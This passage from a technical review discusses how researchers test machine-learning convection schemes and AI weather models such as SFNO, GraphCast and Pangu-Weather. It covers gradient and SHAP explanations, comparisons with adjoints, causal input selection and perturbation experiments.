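In Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, the same researchers and two others tried to predict such crashes without running the climate model. A gradient describes one column in isolation, while the instability comes from the exchange between the column and the winds. So they put the network's gradients into simplified equations for *gravity waves*, the ripples that spread through layered air after something pushes it up or down. For a wave with wavenumber $k$, the equations take the form

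$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix} q \\ s \\ w \end{pmatrix} = T_k \begin{pmatrix} q \\ s \\ w \end{pmatrix},$$

where $q$, $s$ and $w$ are the disturbances to humidity, heat energy and vertical wind at every height, and the matrix $T_k$ contains the gradients. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $T_k$ belongs to one pattern of wave. The real part of $\lambda$ is the rate at which the wave grows, and its imaginary part gives the speed at which the wave travels. The crashes went together with growing waves that travelled faster than about 5 metres per second. Growing waves that stood still did not cause a crash.

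Brenowitz and colleagues could now test the upper-level inputs separately, by setting the matching gradients to zero.

| Upper-level inputs kept | Top speed of the growing waves | Full coupled run |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity and temperature | 50 m/s | Crashed |
| Humidity only | 50 m/s | (not reported) |
| Temperature only | 100 m/s | (not reported) |
| Neither | 1 m/s | Stable |

The gradient map had highlighted humidity, but removing humidity alone still left growing waves, which were even faster. The original diagnosis was incomplete because upper-level temperature, which also responds to the convection below, had to be removed too.

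The same diagnosis would probably have been wrong for a second network. This one was trained on a different simulation, in which a small cloud model ran inside each grid column, and it crashed every coupled run within about two weeks. When Brenowitz and colleagues removed its upper-level inputs too, it still crashed after about three days. They suspect that it fitted its data imperfectly. Its gradients were so noisy that they had to average them over many slightly altered inputs before the wave calculation made sense. The calculation then predicted that feeding the network noisy copies of each input and averaging its predictions would stabilize the waves once the noise reached about 16%. In coupled runs, no simulation with 15% noise or less lasted more than 21 days, while those with 20% noise lasted much longer. The wave calculation anticipated the instability of both networks, but only the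 first had an obvious confusion of cause and effect.

### Rain as a predictor of convection

In *Interpretable multiscale Machine Learning-Based Parameterizations of Convection for ICON*, Heuer, Schwabe and colleagues (2023) worked with more realistic weather. They trained networks on two months of tropical Atlantic simulations from ICON, a climate and weather model developed in Germany. The simulations used a 2.5 km grid, and the data were averaged to about 80 km. The inputs were the three components of the wind, a measure of heat energy, and five forms of water: vapour, cloud water, cloud ice, rain and snow. The networks had to predict the amounts of heat, momentum and water that convection carries up or down at each height, along with rainfall and a few cloud properties.

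The most accurate model was a *U-Net*, a convolutional network that compresses the column to a few coarse layers and then expands it, which lets it use both shallow and deep patterns. It explained about 90% of the variance in the test data ($R^2 \approx 0.90$). Heuer and colleagues then calculated SHAP values, which attributed more than 50% of the total importance to rain water. Snow came second because of its large influence in the upper layers. Rain and snow also ranked highest in the other deep networks.

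SHAP alone could not show that this was a mistake. Rain does affect convection, since it cools the air as it evaporates, and the cold air spreading out beneath a storm can help to organise new ones. A high score for rain might have meant that the network had learned this effect. The argument against that reading is that rain in the stored data is a sign that convection is already happening, whereas in a coupled run the scheme would rarely receive convective rain unless it had already predicted the convection. Heuer and colleagues also averaged inputs and targets over the same three hourly snapshots, so some of the rain in the input could have fallen from the convection that the network had to predict. This made it harder to separate rain's effect on convection from its role as a sign of convection.

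Retraining the U-Net without rain and snow lowered $R^2$ by only about 0.03, so the other inputs evidently contained nearly all the information needed. A researcher judging by the test data alone would still have chosen the network with rain and snow.

The two U-Nets were compared in use by coupling each to ICON, either over the whole globe or only in the tropics with ICON's conventional scheme elsewhere. Each of the four configurations had ten runs of up to half a year, with start dates on ten consecutive days.

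| U-Net | Where it replaced the conventional scheme | Result of the ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | Whole globe | All became unstable after about 6 to 18 hours |
| Without rain and snow | Whole globe | Lasted at least 16 days and about 115 on average; two completed 180 days |
| All inputs | Tropics | All completed 180 days |
| Without rain and snow | Tropics | All completed 180 days |

Heuer and colleagues take the global runs as support for their diagnosis, but unfamiliar inputs could explain part of the very large difference. Both networks were trained only on data from the tropical Atlantic, where there is hardly any snow in the lower atmosphere. The runs began in February, when there is plenty of snow at those heights farther north. A network that relied on snow would then receive it at heights where it had almost never occurred in training, and might fail because of that even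 if its use of snow in the tropics were physically correct.

The tropical runs avoid most of this problem. In them, the two networks were equally stable but produced different amounts of rain. Heuer and colleagues compared the 99.99th percentile of rainfall, a measure of the most extreme downpours, over the first two weeks of one run of each kind. It was 13.1 mm per hour for the U-Net without rain and snow as inputs, 6.7 for the conventional scheme and 1.3 for the U-Net with all inputs. The fine-grained simulation had 18.4, although for a smaller region and different months. The U-Net with all inputs also produced far too little rain on average.

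I would expect this failure from a network that can't predict convection without rain, like the toy network with $r = 1$. I find it more convincing than the global crashes because the diagnosis explains the direction of the error. However, it comes from a short period, and after a month the better U-Net had smoothed away most of the structure in the tropical water vapour.

### A tree model with similar skill

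Heuer and colleagues also trained gradient boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The trees reached an $R^2$ of about 0.84, not far below the U-Net, but their SHAP values were very different. Without rain and snow, the U-Net's largest influences mostly linked neighbouring heights, and many had a plausible explanation, such as fast horizontal wind at one level adding momentum to the level above. The tree model's influences were scattered over distant heights with almost no coherent pattern. A second way of estimating the SHAP values gave nearly the same result, and a random forest, which also uses decision trees, gave similar results.

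Heuer and colleagues describe these patterns as mostly unphysical and expect the tree model to do worse outside its training data, but they never coupled it to ICON to test this. Other researchers have run random forests stably in simplified climate models. Part of the scatter may also arise because a tree can split on any of several neighbouring heights that carry almost the same information. The map would then look random even if the trees used the right layer of air. Heuer and colleagues acknowledge that many of their physical readings of the U-Net's map are "rather subjective".

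### Selecting inputs by causal tests

In both convection cases a person looked at an explanation, recognised a suspicious input and removed it by hand. Iglesias-Suarez, Gentine and colleagues (2023), in *Causally-informed Deep Learning to Improve Climate Models and Projections*, tried to automate the choice before training. Their method drops an input if it tells us nothing more about the output once we know the other, stronger inputs. The test uses the *partial correlation*. For an input $U$, an output $C$ and another input $M$, it is

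$$\rho_{UC\cdot M} = \frac{\rho_{UC} - \rho_{UM}\,\rho_{CM}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{UM}^2)(1-\rho_{CM}^2)}}.$$

Suppose upper-level humidity $U$ has a correlation of 0.72 with convection, which makes it look important. If low-level moisture $M$ has a correlation of 0.9 with convection and 0.8 with $U$, the numerator of the partial correlation between $U$ and convection, controlling for $M$, is $0.72 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0$. $M$ accounts for the entire correlation between $U$ and convection, so the method drops $U$.

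Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues ran this test in each of 8,192 columns of a simulated ocean planet and kept the inputs that passed in a large enough share of them. On average, 48 of 94 inputs remained for each output. The selection was physically sensible, since most influences came from nearby heights or the lowest few kilometres. It changed by only around 5% when they repeated it in climates 4 °C warmer and colder.

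Interpreting these inputs as causes depends on assumptions, above all that the data include every common cause. It also depends on timing: in this simulation the inputs always come before the outputs, so an input can't be a result of the convection it helps to predict. Heuer and colleagues suggest using the method in future to address their own problem, but their data lack this separation in time. Rain that has just fallen from a storm contains information about the storm that no other input has, so it could easily pass the method's test.

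Next, they trained one set of networks on the selected inputs and another on all 94. The two sets were almost equally accurate on test data. SHAP showed that the networks with all inputs linked heating near the ground to temperatures throughout the atmosphere, in no clear pattern. The networks with only the selected inputs mostly lacked such links, but this isn't independent confirmation, because a network can't rely on an input it never receives.

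The coupled runs are more informative. With the selected inputs, the model stayed close to the original climate for a year. With all inputs, it was too cold in the tropics and produced two tropical rain belts instead of one. It still ran without crashing, so stability again did not reveal the spurious links.

Those links may not have caused the errors. The network that Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine trained in 2018 on the same kind of data used all the inputs and had neither fault. When Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues used one selection threshold for every output instead of tuning it for each, the errors resembled those of the networks with all inputs, and some other thresholds made the model unstable. Networks with equal test scores can perform very differently when coupled, and comparing many retrained networks of each kind would show how much of the difference comes from the selection.

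The selection didn't help in a climate 4 °C warmer, where both sets of networks predicted poorly, as the 2018 network had. Choosing the right inputs does not constrain a network's predictions outside the range of its training data.

### Misleading predictors in downscaling

*Downscaling* estimates local climate from the coarse maps that a global climate model produces. Researchers train a network on past weather and apply it to simulations of the future, so a spurious link can stay hidden until the climate changes. *Using Explainability to Inform Statistical Downscaling Based on Deep Learning* (González-Abad, Baño-Medina and Gutiérrez, 2023) compared three convolutional networks that estimate daily temperatures across North America. Each received maps of temperature, humidity, wind and the height of pressure surfaces at several levels. All three did about equally well in tests on past weather.

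They then applied the networks to a climate model's simulation of strong warming up to 2100. One network, a U-Net, projected roughly as much warming as the climate model. The other two, DeepESD and CNN-PAN, projected far more warming in central and southern regions, especially in summer, with differences of over 2 °C in some cases.

Integrated gradients suggested a reason. The U-Net estimated each place's temperature mostly from conditions nearby. DeepESD and especially CNN-PAN also drew on scattered, distant locations, most strongly for places in the far south in August. Both end in dense layers, which connect every part of the map to every output, whereas the U-Net has only local filters. González-Abad and colleagues add that southern temperatures vary little, so mistakes there add little to the total error and training does less to correct them.

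Such links could bias a network's estimates as the climate warms. If a network adds 0.2 times the temperature anomaly of a distant place to its estimate, the error in today's climate is small and averages out. But if that place warms by 5 °C, the estimate will be 1 °C too high every day.

González-Abad and colleagues present the maps as an explanation for a problem they had already found, although the maps came from past weather alone and could have been used to anticipate it before anyone ran the future simulation. The use of distant locations also only partly matches where the warming was implausible. In the northwest, DeepESD and CNN-PAN also used distant locations, yet their warming there was not among the implausible results. At an example location in the central region, all three networks relied mainly on nearby conditions, although two of them produced too much warming in that region.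 Retraining CNN-PAN with distant inputs blocked would test this explanation directly.

The projections could also be compared only with the climate model's own warming, since there are no observations of the future. In this task, a local predictor is not necessarily a causal one. The coarse temperature over a city predicts the city's temperature well because the two are nearly the same quantity, and it can be expected to remain a good predictor as the climate warms.

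### Learned parameterizations since 2025

Learned schemes that remain stable when coupled to a climate model are no longer rare. In *Beyond the Training Data* (2025), a neural convection scheme trained on data from another climate model ran in ICON for at least 20 simulated years. The network estimates its own error, and ICON blends in the conventional scheme where the network's confidence is low. The scheme's designers also added noise to the inputs during training. In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran ICON for a simulated decade with a learned scheme for the formation of cloud droplets, ice and rain. They credit the scheme's stability to physical constraints and repeated testing in the coupled model.

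*Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) tested network designs inspired by the winners of a public competition. A longer list of inputs improved every design on stored data, but in the coupled model it helped some and harmed others. This fits the earlier result that adding rain water as an input raised the test score but made the simulation worse, though unfamiliar input values could have the same effect. All three projects mainly report coupled performance, and stability in coupled runs can't show whether a scheme still relies on the effects of convection.

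Ismaili, Jnglin Wills and Beucler (2026), in *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes*, examine the inputs with SHAP and by retraining networks on fewer of them. Their network predicts the vertical transport of heat, moisture and momentum by fronts and slanting updraughts over the Gulf Stream region. They left out sea-surface temperature and the fraction of land from the start, because the network could have used them to identify each location and memorise its typical weather.

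Their results also suggest that some distant influences are physical. Information from other heights and from neighbouring columns improved the predictions, and Ismaili and colleagues connect this with fronts and outbreaks of cold air, which extend over many levels. An influence from far away may be spurious in a tropical storm column but physical in a midlatitude front, so judging it requires knowledge of the process as well as the pattern on a map.

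Researchers are most wary of using vertical wind as an input. When they average a fine-grained simulation into large boxes, the averaged wind still contains the updraughts of the small-scale weather that the network is supposed to predict. Ismaili and colleagues show that this average doesn't represent the vertical wind in a coarse model. Without vertical wind, their network needed many other inputs to perform reasonably well.

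Without rain and snow as inputs, Heuer and colleagues' improved U-Net relied most on vertical wind and cloud water. Heuer and colleagues considered this reasonable because they had used both to define convection when they selected the training data. But storms produce updraughts and cloud water as well as rain, so the retrained network may now rely on two other effects of convection. Removing these inputs too, and repeating the tropical runs, would show whether the U-Net can predict convection from the conditions that precede it.

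## Gradients of AI weather models compared with those of physics-based models

Brenowitz and Bretherton could tell that their convection network responded wrongly because Kuang had already measured how simulated clouds respond. The adjoint of a physics-based weather model allows a similar comparison for AI models that forecast the whole atmosphere. Researchers choose a real event and one forecast quantity, map how sensitive that quantity is to the starting conditions in each model, and compare the two maps.

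Unlike in the convection test by Chen and colleagues, the adjoint comes from a separate model, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the network is wrong. Agreement is easier to interpret, because two models built so differently are unlikely to agree by chance.

### Cyclone Xynthia

Xynthia formed near the Azores in February 2010, strengthened quickly on its way to France and killed more than 50 people. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, traced its winds back through SFNO, the AI model that Bonev and colleagues had stabilised with spherical harmonics. Their forecast quantity was the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours ahead,

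$$J = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(u_i^2 + v_i^2\right),$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the eastward and northward winds at each of the $N$ grid points in the bay. For comparison they used maps that Doyle and others had published in 2014 from the adjoint of COAMPS, a US Navy weather model.

In both models, the wind over the bay depends strongly on a filament of moisture about 40 km wide. The filament lies inside an atmospheric river and runs from west of the Azores towards Portugal. Extra moisture in the filament strengthens the wind, while extra moisture beside it has the opposite effect, so the wind depends on the contrast in moisture as well as the amount. The two models' maps for the northward wind share an S-shaped pattern west of Portugal.

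Any model that moves moist air with the wind would trace the storm back to roughly this area, so the location alone is evidence of little more than transport. The change of sign beside the filament and the matching shape in the wind are less likely to arise by chance. Xynthia was in SFNO's training data but made up only 0.01% of the samples, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

SFNO's sensitivity maps are blurrier than the adjoint's, although SFNO has the finer grid, and their peaks are lower. The sensitivities still add up to similar totals over the whole map, and Baño-Medina and colleagues think irrelevant features make up for SFNO's lower peaks. SFNO's wind forecast also responds to moisture high in the atmosphere, for which they know of no physical reason. They call the comparison "purely qualitative" and do not score the agreement.

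SFNO's forecast is much more sensitive to *geopotential*, which measures the height of a pressure surface, than to any other variable. Baño-Medina and colleagues found the same in two typhoons and suspect that SFNO has not learned fully consistent links between its variables. Part of the problem may lie in reading the maps one variable at a time, because temperature and geopotential cannot vary independently in the real atmosphere. Warm air takes up more room, so warming the layer between 1000 and 700 hPa by 1 °C lifts the 700 hPa surface, and every pressure surface above it, by about 10 metres. In units of geopotential that is about 102 m² s⁻². The effect of a realistic warming is therefore

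$$\frac{dJ}{dT} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial T} + 102\sum_k \frac{\partial J}{\partial \Phi_k},$$

where $T$ is the layer's average temperature and $\Phi_k$ is the geopotential at each level from 700 hPa up. A gradient map for temperature shows only the first term. Training can divide the effect between the two terms in many ways, as it could between moisture and temperature in the rain networks. In land data assimilation, *On the Importance of the Jacobian of a DNN Observation Operator* likewise warns that redundant inputs can give a network inaccurate sensitivities, which remain hidden when researchers check only its predictions. Adding up the effects of linked variables before comparing the maps would be fairer to the network.

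*Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity* (Doyle and Lloveras, 2026) reports correlations of at least 0.7 between the sensitivities of AI and physics-based models in more than 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. A correlation of 0.7 is far above chance but accounts for only about half of the variation in the adjoint's map. Xynthia therefore seems typical, both in the broad agreement between the two kinds of model and in their differences of detail.

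### GraphCast over six hours

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about GraphCast. They chose a point in the core of a jet stream, about 10 km up, on 1 January 2022. They calculated how the temperature there depended on the atmosphere six hours earlier, and compared GraphCast's result with that from the adjoint of MPAS-A, a physics-based model.

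In MPAS-A, the temperature depended on a wave-like pattern upstream, as expected in a strong westerly wind. GraphCast's temperature map was blank except for an implausible spike at the chosen point. Its wind and humidity maps had the same spike but also showed upstream patterns, and the wind pattern was about as strong as MPAS-A's. GraphCast's sensitivity to humidity was about ten times as strong as MPAS-A's, with large values above the jet that were absent from the adjoint.

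Tian and colleagues checked GraphCast's derivatives against its response to very small changes in its input, and the two agreed almost exactly, so the maps accurately show GraphCast's sensitivities and the spike is a property of the model.

GraphCast's design suggests how the spike could arise. Because it adds its predicted change $f$ to the current state, the sensitivity of a point to its own earlier value is

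$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}_{i,\,t+\Delta t}}{\partial x_{i,t}} = 1 + \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_{i,t}}.$$

A jet of 50 metres per second carries air more than 1,000 km in six hours, so the old value at the point should hardly matter and the last term should be close to −1. But real temperature fields are smooth, so the network can estimate the old value from neighbouring points, or from geopotential, and subtract that estimate instead. Its forecasts would be just as good, but the 1 would remain in the gradient. GraphCast might also get its information about upstream warmth from geopotential, which would explain the blank temperature map. Neither idea has been tested, but a combined map for temperature and geopotential would be a simple first test.

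The tenfold difference in sensitivity to humidity is weaker evidence against GraphCast than it seems, because the adjoint of MPAS-A covers only the flow that the grid resolves and leaves out processes such as convection. Without condensation, water vapour affects the flow mainly by making air slightly lighter. Adding one gram of vapour to a kilogram of air lowers its density about as much as warming it by 0.15 °C, whereas condensing that gram would warm the air by about 2.5 °C. A model that includes condensation could therefore easily be ten times more sensitive to humidity in moist air. This can't explain the large values above the jet, where the air is usually very dry. It also applies less to the cases that Tian and colleagues chose to keep the missing processes unimportant.

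Tian and colleagues also examined NeuralGCM. Its sensitivities had recognisable upstream patterns but were noisy from one level to the next, especially for temperature. They attribute the patterns to the model's conventional solver and the noise to its neural network. This explanation fits the results, but running the solver without the network would test it more directly.

### Whether the two studies conflict

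The studies of Xynthia and of the jet stream differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | Baño-Medina and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | SFNO | GraphCast and NeuralGCM |
| Lead time | 36 hours | 6 hours |
| Forecast quantity | Wind energy averaged over a bay | Temperature at one point |
| Physics-based adjoint | COAMPS, with clouds and convection | MPAS-A, resolved flow only |
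| Main agreement | Moisture filament and wind pattern upstream | Upstream pattern in the wind |
| Main disagreement | Blurring, stray signal high up, reliance on geopotential | Spike at the chosen point, blank temperature map, noise between levels |

The choice of AI model probably isn't the whole explanation. Doyle and Lloveras also use GraphCast, and they illustrate the agreement at 48 hours by comparing its sensitivities with those of COAMPS for a 2019 flood in California. The size of the target seems to matter more. Averaging over a bay smooths out errors at single grid points, while a single-point target exposes them fully. GraphCast may have learned how large weather systems move and grow without learning how the atmosphere responds to a disturbance one grid box wide, which never occurs in its training data.

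On this reading, both results can be right, and which one matters depends on the use. Someone deciding where to send a research aircraft needs the broad pattern. In data assimilation, a single measurement can change the starting conditions through the adjoint, and Tian and colleagues warn that GraphCast's noise would then spread to places the measurement provides no information about. Researchers could test this reading by using one AI model, one adjoint and one storm, and varying only the lead time and the target's size.

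Adjoints become unreliable beyond a few days, so Doyle and Lloveras checked GraphCast's five-day sensitivities against theory instead. They studied Storm Pedro, which flooded parts of France in February 2026. The sensitive areas tilt upstream with height, against the change in wind. Disturbances with this tilt can draw energy from the wind and grow quickly, and adjoints show the same tilt over shorter periods. Checking the tilt is a more specific test than checking that the sensitive area lies upwind, but it tests only the shape of the sensitivity pattern, not its magnitude.

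### A model trained without a reanalysis

SFNO and GraphCast both learned from ERA5, so some of their realistic sensitivities could reflect ECMWF's equations more than the measurements. GraphDOP, an experimental ECMWF model, avoids this problem because it learns directly from satellite and surface measurements.

*Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) calculates how GraphDOP's 12-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean, depended on microwave readings from a satellite. The sensitivities were weak early in training, but by the end they formed a clear pattern, strongest to the west of the island, where its weather comes from. The second case is a forecast of air pressure for November 2022, when the remains of Hurricane Martin struck Ireland. One day ahead, the forecast was sensitive to an area just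 west of Ireland. Two and three days ahead, the sensitive area was farther west, around the low-pressure systems that were moving in.

These patterns can't have come from a reanalysis, because GraphDOP wasn't trained on one. Its design limits how far information can travel in each layer, which could explain a lack of sensitivity to distant regions but doesn't obviously explain why it is more sensitive to the west than to the east. The patterns are still only modest evidence of physical understanding, because weather in these latitudes moves eastward and a linear regression on the same measurements would probably also give more weight to readings from the west. Laloyaux and colleagues had no physics-based adjoint to compare with in either case. They compare GraphDOP's processing to the equations of fluid motion but describe such comparisons as "arguably speculations".

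They also used the gradients to estimate how much each measurement improved the forecast, a calculation that weather services have long made with adjoints. If $x_i$ is a measurement, $x'_i$ is the value that the previous forecast predicted for it, and $e$ is the error of the new forecast, the impact of the measurement is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\cdot\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\partial e}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x'} + \frac{\partial e}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x}\right).$$

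This method is integrated gradients with the previous forecast as the baseline, except that it averages the gradient at the two ends of the line between baseline and input instead of along the whole line. Meteorologists therefore have a form of attribution, but it divides up a change in forecast error rather than the forecast itself.

In one-day forecasts of temperature about 1.5 km up along the Antarctic coast, weather balloons accounted for 3% of the total impact and one of the infrared satellite channels for 2%. In four-day forecasts, the balloons' share fell to 0.5% and the satellite channel's rose to 3%. This makes sense, because the air that reaches the coast after four days starts out over regions with few balloons.

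*Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models* (Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok, 2025) checks the gradients of ConvCastNet, a smaller network trained on ERA5, against a second test. The gradients show that errors in mid-latitude forecasts depend on upstream weather and sea-surface temperatures but hardly at all on the tropics. Replacing the tropical part of the forecast with the real weather at every step also barely changed the mid-latitude forecast. This agreement suggests that the gradients describe ConvCastNet accurately, but both tests used the same network, so they can't show whether the real tropics have as little influence on mid-latitude weather.

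### Adjusting the start of a forecast

Hakim (2026) argues that the next phase of the AI revolution in forecasting will involve the models' gradients. An example is his work with Vonich, which uses GraphCast's gradients to search for better starting conditions. In Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, each search begins with a forecast from ERA5. They measure the forecast's squared error $L$ against ERA5 for the following days, calculate its gradient with respect to the starting state $x$, and take a small step that lowers the error:

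$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. They repeat this hundreds of times, first for the opening two days and then for longer and longer periods, up to 14 days.

They ran this search for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. An 86% reduction in squared error is a reduction of about 63% in the typical size of an error. In 61 cases they extended the search to 32 days, and the runs remained skilful by a common standard for 27.5 days, although meteorologists usually put the limit for such forecasts at about two weeks. These runs are not forecasts in the ordinary sense, because the search uses the same weather that the run then reproduces.

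This result has two possible explanations. ERA5's initial conditions may contain real errors that the gradient-based adjustments correct, in which case GraphCast's sensitivities must be realistic enough to improve on a reanalysis. Or the adjusted initial conditions may contain errors that cancel GraphCast's own.

A good fit is not enough to choose between them. For example, suppose a quantity is really 10 today and doubles to 20 over the forecast period. The reanalysis gives 9.5, and the network multiplies by 1.9 instead of 2. A second, perfect model starts from the same states.

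| What is adjusted | Starting value | Network's factor | Network's forecast | Second model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5 | 1.9 | 18.05 | 19 |
| Only the start | 10.53 | 1.9 | 20 | 21.05 |
| Only the network | 9.5 | 2.11 | 20 | 19 |
| Both, correctly | 10 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

Adjusting only the starting value makes the network's forecast perfect by pushing that value past the true value of 10. The overshoot is detectable with the second model, because its forecast from the adjusted value is slightly worse than its forecast before the adjustment.

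Vonich and Hakim ran this kind of check with Pangu-Weather. In an earlier study of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, the states adjusted for GraphCast had improved Pangu-Weather's ten-day forecast about as much as GraphCast's, which suggested that the adjustments corrected real errors. Over the 732 cases, however, Pangu-Weather's average improvement peaked at only 21%, on the fourth day, so most of the benefit was specific to GraphCast, unlike in the heatwave study.

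The average correction is also ambiguous. It strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Random day-to-day errors would mostly cancel in the average, so this pattern suggests a systematic error. ERA5 might make the circulation too weak, or GraphCast might weaken it during a forecast, in which case a stronger initial circulation would compensate.

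Vonich and Hakim repeated the search for 12 cases with MERRA-2, a different reanalysis, and got equal or slightly larger improvements. This rules out the possibility that the improvements occur only with the data GraphCast was trained on, but it doesn't show that the corrections fix real errors. If the search can fit GraphCast to one reconstruction of the weather, it can presumably fit it to another.

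### Separating errors in the start from errors in the network

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tried to distinguish the two interpretations using forecasts from 36 starting dates in 2017. They first kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each date. This reduced the ten-day error by 86%, about as much as adjusting the starting state did. Even a correction with 1,536 adjustable parameters, about 0.004% of the size of the network, reduced the error by 71%.

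That last figure is a strong reason for caution. Small changes grow quickly in a chaotic forecast, so it may take very little freedom of any kind to steer one along a path that is already known. The success of a correction then says little about where the original error was. When Vonich and Hakim adjusted the start and the network together, the combined improvement stayed between 74% and 80% however they divided the work. (These figures, and those below, refer to the typical error in the height of the 500 hPa surface over ten days.)

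They then used Pangu-Weather to check changes to the starting state. The search could make a change only if it improved both models' forecasts. If a change improved only GraphCast's forecasts, the search adjusted GraphCast instead.

| | Without the referee | With the referee |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, adjusted start only | 79% | 31% |
| Pangu-Weather, same adjusted start | 14% | 21% |
| GraphCast, adjusted start and adjusted network | (not applicable) | 75% |

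The gap between the two models shrank from 64 percentage points to 10, with almost no loss in GraphCast's combined performance. Most of the adjustments that the original search made to the starting state could therefore be made to the network just as well. This favours compensation as the main explanation for the large improvements.

The remaining 31% can't simply be attributed to real errors in ERA5 and the rest to GraphCast's errors. From an unadjusted starting state, the adjustments to the network improved the forecast by 7% on the first day but made it 9% worse on the fifth. They depend on the starting state they were fitted with, and may partly be overfitting. Pangu-Weather's 21% improvement is also inflated, because the search kept only changes that improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts for those same dates. The 14% improvement without this selection is a fairer test, and it suggests that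 some of the corrections do more than compensate for GraphCast's errors.

Even that part may not be a correction towards the real atmosphere. Both networks learned from ERA5, and the studies score both against it, so a bias in ERA5 or an error common to the two networks could go undetected. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this, and write that their new results raise doubts about their earlier interpretation of the 30-day runs. They call for tests with other models and independent observations. The most direct test would compare the adjusted starting states with balloon or aircraft measurements that ERA5 did not use. If the gradient-based adjustments correct real errors, the adjusted states should be closer to those measurements than ERA5 is.

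## Experiments that disturb AI weather models and observe the response

An explanation can reveal a physical process only if the network has learned one. Researchers can test whether it has without a heat map by changing the network's input and checking whether its forecast responds as the atmosphere would. Many of the experiments below use changes much larger than the small ones whose effects a gradient describes, or start from conditions that never occur in the training data, where memorised patterns should help less.

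### Four classical experiments on Pangu-Weather

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, started Pangu-Weather from the average of many winters or summers, a smoother state than any real day. The network would normally turn this average into something else, so they subtracted that drift at every step. If $N(x)$ is the network's forecast from state $x$, and $\bar x$ is the average state, then

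$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - \big[N(\bar x) - \bar x\big] + f,$$

where $f$ is any steady heating they add. Without a disturbance the state stays at $\bar x$ for ever, so every change is a response to the disturbance. They kept the disturbances local because physics limits how fast a local change can spread. Nothing in the training imposes such a limit, and Hakim and Masanam expected the whole globe to respond at once. It didn't in any of the four experiments.

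| Disturbance | What theory and observations predict | Pangu-Weather's response |
|---|---|---|
| Steady heating of 0.1 °C a day in the tropics around 120°E | Winds along the equator blow towards the heating, with a cyclonic circulation on each side; a train of highs and lows spreads to higher latitudes | All of these; by day 20 the highs and lows exceeded 100 metres in the height of the 500 hPa surface |
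| A trough high above the western North Pacific in winter | A storm forms at the surface to the east, then lines up with the trough as it matures; new waves appear downstream | A storm by day 2, nearly lined up by day 4, with waves reaching North America |
| A low in the 500 hPa surface with no wind around it | Air flows into the low, and the Earth's rotation turns it over several hours until it circles the low | Air nearly circling the low after six hours |
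| A weak low over the tropical Atlantic in late summer | It becomes a hurricane only if it starts strong enough and the air is moist | Lows deeper than about 5 hPa intensified rapidly; a strong one in completely dry air decayed |

The low without wind is the hardest of these tests to pass by matching patterns, because wind and pressure outside the tropics are nearly always close to balance in ERA5. After one hour the air was moving towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours it was moving at about 10 and had turned clockwise, and after six it blew almost along the height contours. Meanwhile the low filled from −100 to −58 metres. The speeds are about right. A 100-metre low that fades out over 2,000 km has slopes of around 100 metres per 1,000 km, which accelerate air by $9.8 \times 100/1{,}000{,}000 \approx 0.001$ m/s², or 3.5 metres per second in an hour. Hakim and Masanam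 used separately trained versions of the network for steps of one, three and six hours, so luck is unlikely to explain the orderly sequence. When they moved the low to the equator, where the Earth's rotation has little effect on the wind, the air flowed straight into its centre.

The storm and hurricane experiments are easier to explain as interpolation between training examples. Hakim and Masanam built both starting disturbances by regression on ERA5, so each was the pattern that typically accompanies low pressure at that location, and the training data contain many examples of what usually follows. A network that had learned only that hurricanes don't form in dry air would also produce the dry-air result, and Hakim and Masanam describe what the network has learned as a "conditional association". A harder test would be to lower the humidity by 10% in both Pangu-Weather and a physics-based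 model and compare how much each storm weakens.

They ran no physics-based model for comparison, so the experiments test the shape and timing of the response more than its strength. The experiments can't show whether 100 metres is the right response to such weak heating. They conclude that the network "encodes realistic physics". In a conference abstract with the same title, Hakim (2024) went further and wrote that the network had learned "real physics, not just statistical pattern matching".

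The contrast between learning physics and interpolating from training data is a little too sharp, since a network can do both. If it interpolates between thousands of real examples of air circulating around a low-pressure system, it has learned a relation that holds across a wide range of states, and an explanation could reveal that relation. The experiments don't establish how far outside that range the relation holds.

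### Balance in forecasts and in tropical cyclones

Later work has looked for physical balance in ordinary forecasts. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) checks for two kinds of balance. In *geostrophic balance*, the force from pressure differences cancels the effect of the Earth's rotation, so the wind blows along the pressure contours. A forecast with a deep low and no wind circling it would violate this balance. In *hydrostatic balance*, the upward push of air pressure cancels the weight of the air. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) reports that GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather come about as close to geostrophic balance as ERA5 does once ERA5 is smoothed to match their blurrier forecasts.

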